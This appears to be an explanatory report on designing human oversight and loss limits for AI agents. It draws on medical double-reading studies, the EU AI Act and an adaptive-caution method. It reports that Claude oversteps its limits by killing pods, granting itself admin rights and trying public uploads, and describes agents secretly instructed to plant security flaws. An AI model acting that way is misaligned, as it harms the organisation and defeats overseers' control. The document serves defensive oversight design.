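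| Approvals needed out of five | Dangers let through | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 (a majority) | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 5 (anyone can veto) | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Blocking a safe file edit wastes a few minutes, so a majority may be enough for edits, while deleting a customer database may justify requiring all five approvals. Under any of these rules, a refusal has to be final, or the agent can keep resubmitting the request until a panel approves it.

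### How independent second reviewers are

Breast screening is a good test of whether errors are independent, because two people often read each mammogram and later diagnoses reveal cancers that both missed. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings in the Netherlands. Neither radiologist saw the other's verdict, and either could call the woman back for tests, so each could veto an all-clear.

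The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82. False alarms rose from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000 screenings. Both readers missed another 168 cancers. Of these, 162 were found before the next routine screening, and the other six were found because the staff who took the images had raised concerns.

The first readers therefore missed 250 of 866 cancers, or 29%. The second readers found 82 of those 250, so the pair missed 19% of all cancers. If the second readers had also missed 29%, independently of the first, they would have found about 178 of the 250, and the pair would have missed 8% of all cancers. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible yet, and extra readers would not have found those.

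The choice of second reader matters too. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a study of eight radiologists, adding a second reader raised the average share of cancers found from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught.

A second reader may also copy the first reader's verdict if they can see it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the verdict was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second recalled 2.3% of women whether the verdict was visible or hidden.

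This is mildly reassuring, since these readers seem to have copied the first reader's alarms but not the all-clears. But most screening centres either always hid the first verdict or never did, and they may have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which screening found 83.1% of cancers when the first verdict was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible.

Seniority also affects copying. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, second readers in Scotland, who could choose to look at the first verdict, agreed with it more often when the first reader was more experienced than they were. A junior reviewer checking a senior colleague's approval may therefore add little, unless the junior has to decide first.

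Double checks in hospitals are often not independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. Only 36 (1%) were checked independently. For 92.5%, one nurse shared information that could influence the other's answer.

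A double check took 6.4 minutes on average, but the required checks had no clear association with fewer errors. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking would have worked. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have been more attentive when the check was their own idea, but they may also have picked doses that differed in other ways.

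*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, calls the second signature "performative at best". One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and saw no reason to repeat the whole process.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that there is too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces medication errors. They note that each nurse may leave responsibility to the other, and that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. They recommend requiring double-checks only in higher-risk situations and making sure a second nurse is available.

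A second person may not help when both people rely on the same machine. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 48 students working alone and 48 pairs flew a simulated aircraft. An automated aid told them when to respond to events. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, which the instruments on the screen contradicted. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either figure.

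Only one member of each pair could press the buttons, and the other had arithmetic problems to solve as well. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a second observer, but not of adding a second person with a veto.

Skitka tried three other remedies. Telling people that they must verify each instruction had no clear effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Teaching them about both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

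### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The main rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop the systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

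The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so each of them has a veto. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

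The word "separately" suggests the two checks should be independent, but Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's verdict. It also sets no maximum miss rate, so an organisation could appoint two trained people without knowing how many false matches they would catch. Skitka's results suggest that awareness of automation bias helps people resist wrong instructions but doesn't help them notice what the machine has missed.

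Even highly qualified overseers may need more support than the Act's wording implies. *Judges-in-the-loop* argues that judges who use high-risk decision-support systems should not be left to oversee them alone, because the task is too big.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

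### When the overseer approves everything

A designer who doesn't know how good the overseers are can assume that they catch nothing and work out how much damage is still possible. The expected loss from an agent's actions is

$$N \times d \times m \times L$$

where *N* is the number of requests, *d* is the share that are dangerous, *m* is the overseer's miss rate and *L* is the average loss when a dangerous action goes ahead.

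Suppose that an agent makes 100 requests a day, one in a thousand is dangerous, and each dangerous action costs 10,000 dollars. If the overseer misses 5% of dangers, the expected loss is 50 dollars a day. It rises to 864 dollars if the overseer misses as many as the typical tester in Anthropic's experiment, and to 1,000 dollars if the overseer misses them all (*m* = 1). Assuming the worst therefore gives an estimate only slightly higher than assuming a typical tester, but a designer who counted on a 5% miss rate could underestimate the loss by a factor of 20.

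*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that the company's argument assumed human oversight was good without showing it. Setting *m* to 1 also avoids this weakness. The remaining limit, *N* × *d* × *L*, applies no matter who is on duty.

It still depends on the danger rate, which is only an estimate. Further training could change it, and so could an attacker who plants instructions in a file the agent reads. If every request became dangerous, the agent in the example could cause losses of a million dollars a day. A cap on losses gives firmer protection, provided that software enforces it and the agent can't change it:

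| Cap on losses | Expected daily loss if 0.1% of requests are dangerous | Daily loss if every request is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per action | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $100 per action | $10 | $10,000 |
| $100 per action and $1,000 per day | at most $10 | $1,000 |

(The table assumes that every dangerous action causes the largest loss allowed.)

The daily cap is the only one of these limits that doesn't weaken as the agent makes more requests. Without it, the agent could get around the $100 limit by splitting a large payment into many small ones.

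A low expected loss can also include a small chance of disaster. A loss of $1,000 on one request in a thousand averages $1 per request, and so does a loss of $10 million on one request in ten million. A company could absorb the first loss but might not survive the second, so it needs to limit the largest possible loss as well as the average.

### Limits that one person can't remove

Anthropic describes three actions that its classifier stopped inside the company. These examples show which kinds of limits would still have helped if both the classifier and a human reviewer had missed the actions.

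In the first case, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A rule that no approval can cover more than 20 pods would have prevented most of the damage, even if nobody had understood the command. The agent could still submit a hundred separate requests, so the rule would also need a daily limit on the total number of pods.

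In the second case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. A company could require two people to approve such roles. If one approver accepts everything, safety depends on the other. If the other approver were like the typical tester, 86.4% of dangerous requests would still get through, so this rule protects against one careless or dishonest person but not against two inattentive ones. The software also has to confirm that the approvals come from two people, not from one person with two accounts.

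In the third, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Nobody can reliably take back a published secret, so the safest rule is to refuse such actions by default. Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own prohibitions.

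A user who wants to go ahead can leave automatic mode or run the command personally. This exception is sensible for an expert, but it lets one person release the action, and refusal by default doesn't protect against the weakest overseer if that person can switch it off. Such exceptions may be common, since 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or disabled prompts for shell commands.

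Designers also have to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. If unanswered requests expire as refusals, an absent overseer can't let a harmful action through, but an overseer who clicks "allow" without reading still can.

Making actions reversible reduces the loss from a wrong approval. When Anthropic graded the harm in real sessions from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file counted as 0, deleting rows from a live database as 7, and leaking a company's entire source code as 10. If the company keeps deleted rows for 30 days in a store that the agent can't touch, it can restore them, provided somebody notices in time that they are missing. Such a store can't undo a leak.

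Delay helps in a similar way, by giving a second person time to cancel an action before it takes effect. A later audit can stop an agent from repeating the harm. Suppose an agent keeps taking the same harmful action, and an auditor examines a random 10% of all actions and recognises half of the harmful ones. The auditor then has a 5% chance of catching each harmful action, so the agent will have taken 20 of them, on average, by the time one is caught. With a cap of 100 dollars per action, the average loss by then is at most 2,000 dollars.

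An auditor who catches nothing provides no limit. Control protocols, which aim to keep an AI system safe even if it is trying to cause harm, have the same weakness because they also rely on competent human audit. Audits still have an advantage over approvals, because a company can give a small sample of actions to its best people, who can see what each action did. The person who approved an action should not audit it.

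Each of these limits also slows legitimate work. Someone who needs to restart two thousand pods has to make a hundred requests, and a delayed repair leaves a customer waiting. Restricting human review to the cases that need it reduces this burden, but how much depends on the agent. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 750 questions about patient records. Without human review, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

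### Becoming more cautious after each loss

Fixed limits may be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that adjusts an agent's caution as it works:

1. The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a safe default, such as doing nothing.
2. Several overseers score every option. For each action, a program measures how far each overseer's score is from that overseer's score for the default, then adds up the differences to get a penalty.
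3. The program multiplies the penalty by a caution level λ, subtracts the result from the action's usefulness, and chooses the option with the highest total.
4. After the action, the program records the loss ℓ, from 0 to 1, and updates λ.

The update is

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \eta\,(\ell - \alpha)$$

Here α is the loss rate the designer will accept, and η controls the size of each adjustment. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a full loss raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions cancel one loss, so λ stays level when one action in 20 causes a loss. If losses are more frequent, λ rises until the program chooses the default every time.

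Overman and Bayati prove that after *T* actions the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ̄ is the level at which the default always wins. If λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 3, the limit in this example is 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.1% after 11,000. It holds for any sequence of cases, including one chosen by an adversary.

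The guarantee can hold even if the overseers are poor judges of danger, as long as every action other than the default changes at least one overseer's score. An overseer who gives everything a 5 adds nothing to the penalty, but it can still work through the other overseers' scores. If all of them give everything a 5, the penalty is always zero and raising λ has no effect. Overseers who barely react to dangerous actions make λ̄ higher, so the guarantee takes longer to become useful.

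The method also assumes that the default never causes a loss. That is reasonable for an agent that can leave a file alone, but not for a car that has to react to a pedestrian.

The method's most demanding assumption is that somebody observes the losses afterwards. A weak overseer does more damage recording losses than scoring proposals. If the person recording them notices only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, the method would hold recorded losses to about 5% in the long run, but the true rate could be 37%. If that person noticed nothing, λ would keep falling and the guarantee would be worthless.

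Overman and Bayati extend the proof to records with random errors that average out to zero. This doesn't cover a habit of overlooking losses, which is a systematic error. They also allow for late reports. If news of a loss can arrive up to *D* actions late, the limit after *T* actions rises by *D*/*T*, so a delay of 50 actions adds five percentage points after 1,000 actions and half a point after 10,000.

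They tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. An agent wrote three solutions to each problem, with different amounts of effort. On average, half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. It never had such instructions for the quickest solution, which served as the default. Ten calls to a smaller model acted as the overseers, each given the proposed solution and four random files from the project.

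| Rule for choosing a solution | Chosen solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets but made the agent much less useful. With a 5% target, the agent solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than it would have by always choosing the default, out of a possible 17-point gain. This comparison may overstate the loss, because many of the unrestricted agent's working solutions probably contained a planted flaw. At the 5% target, 15 flawed solutions still got through.

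Performance fell less in a text-based adventure game in which the agent could earn rewards by acting unethically. With a target of 10%, the rate of avoidable violations was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% for an unrestricted agent. The average reward was 49, compared with 54 without restrictions and 35 for always taking the safest option.

All the overseers in these experiments were AI models. The losses were also easy to record, because the researchers knew which solutions were written under instructions to include a flaw, and another AI model counted the violations in the game. A company would often learn of a hidden flaw only after someone exploited it, if at all.

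The guarantee also limits how often losses happen, not how bad they are. Because λ falls after every safe action, an agent could behave well for months and then cause a disaster that would count as one loss among thousands. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An action such as publishing a company's source code still needs a fixed prohibition, because becoming more cautious afterwards would not get the code back.
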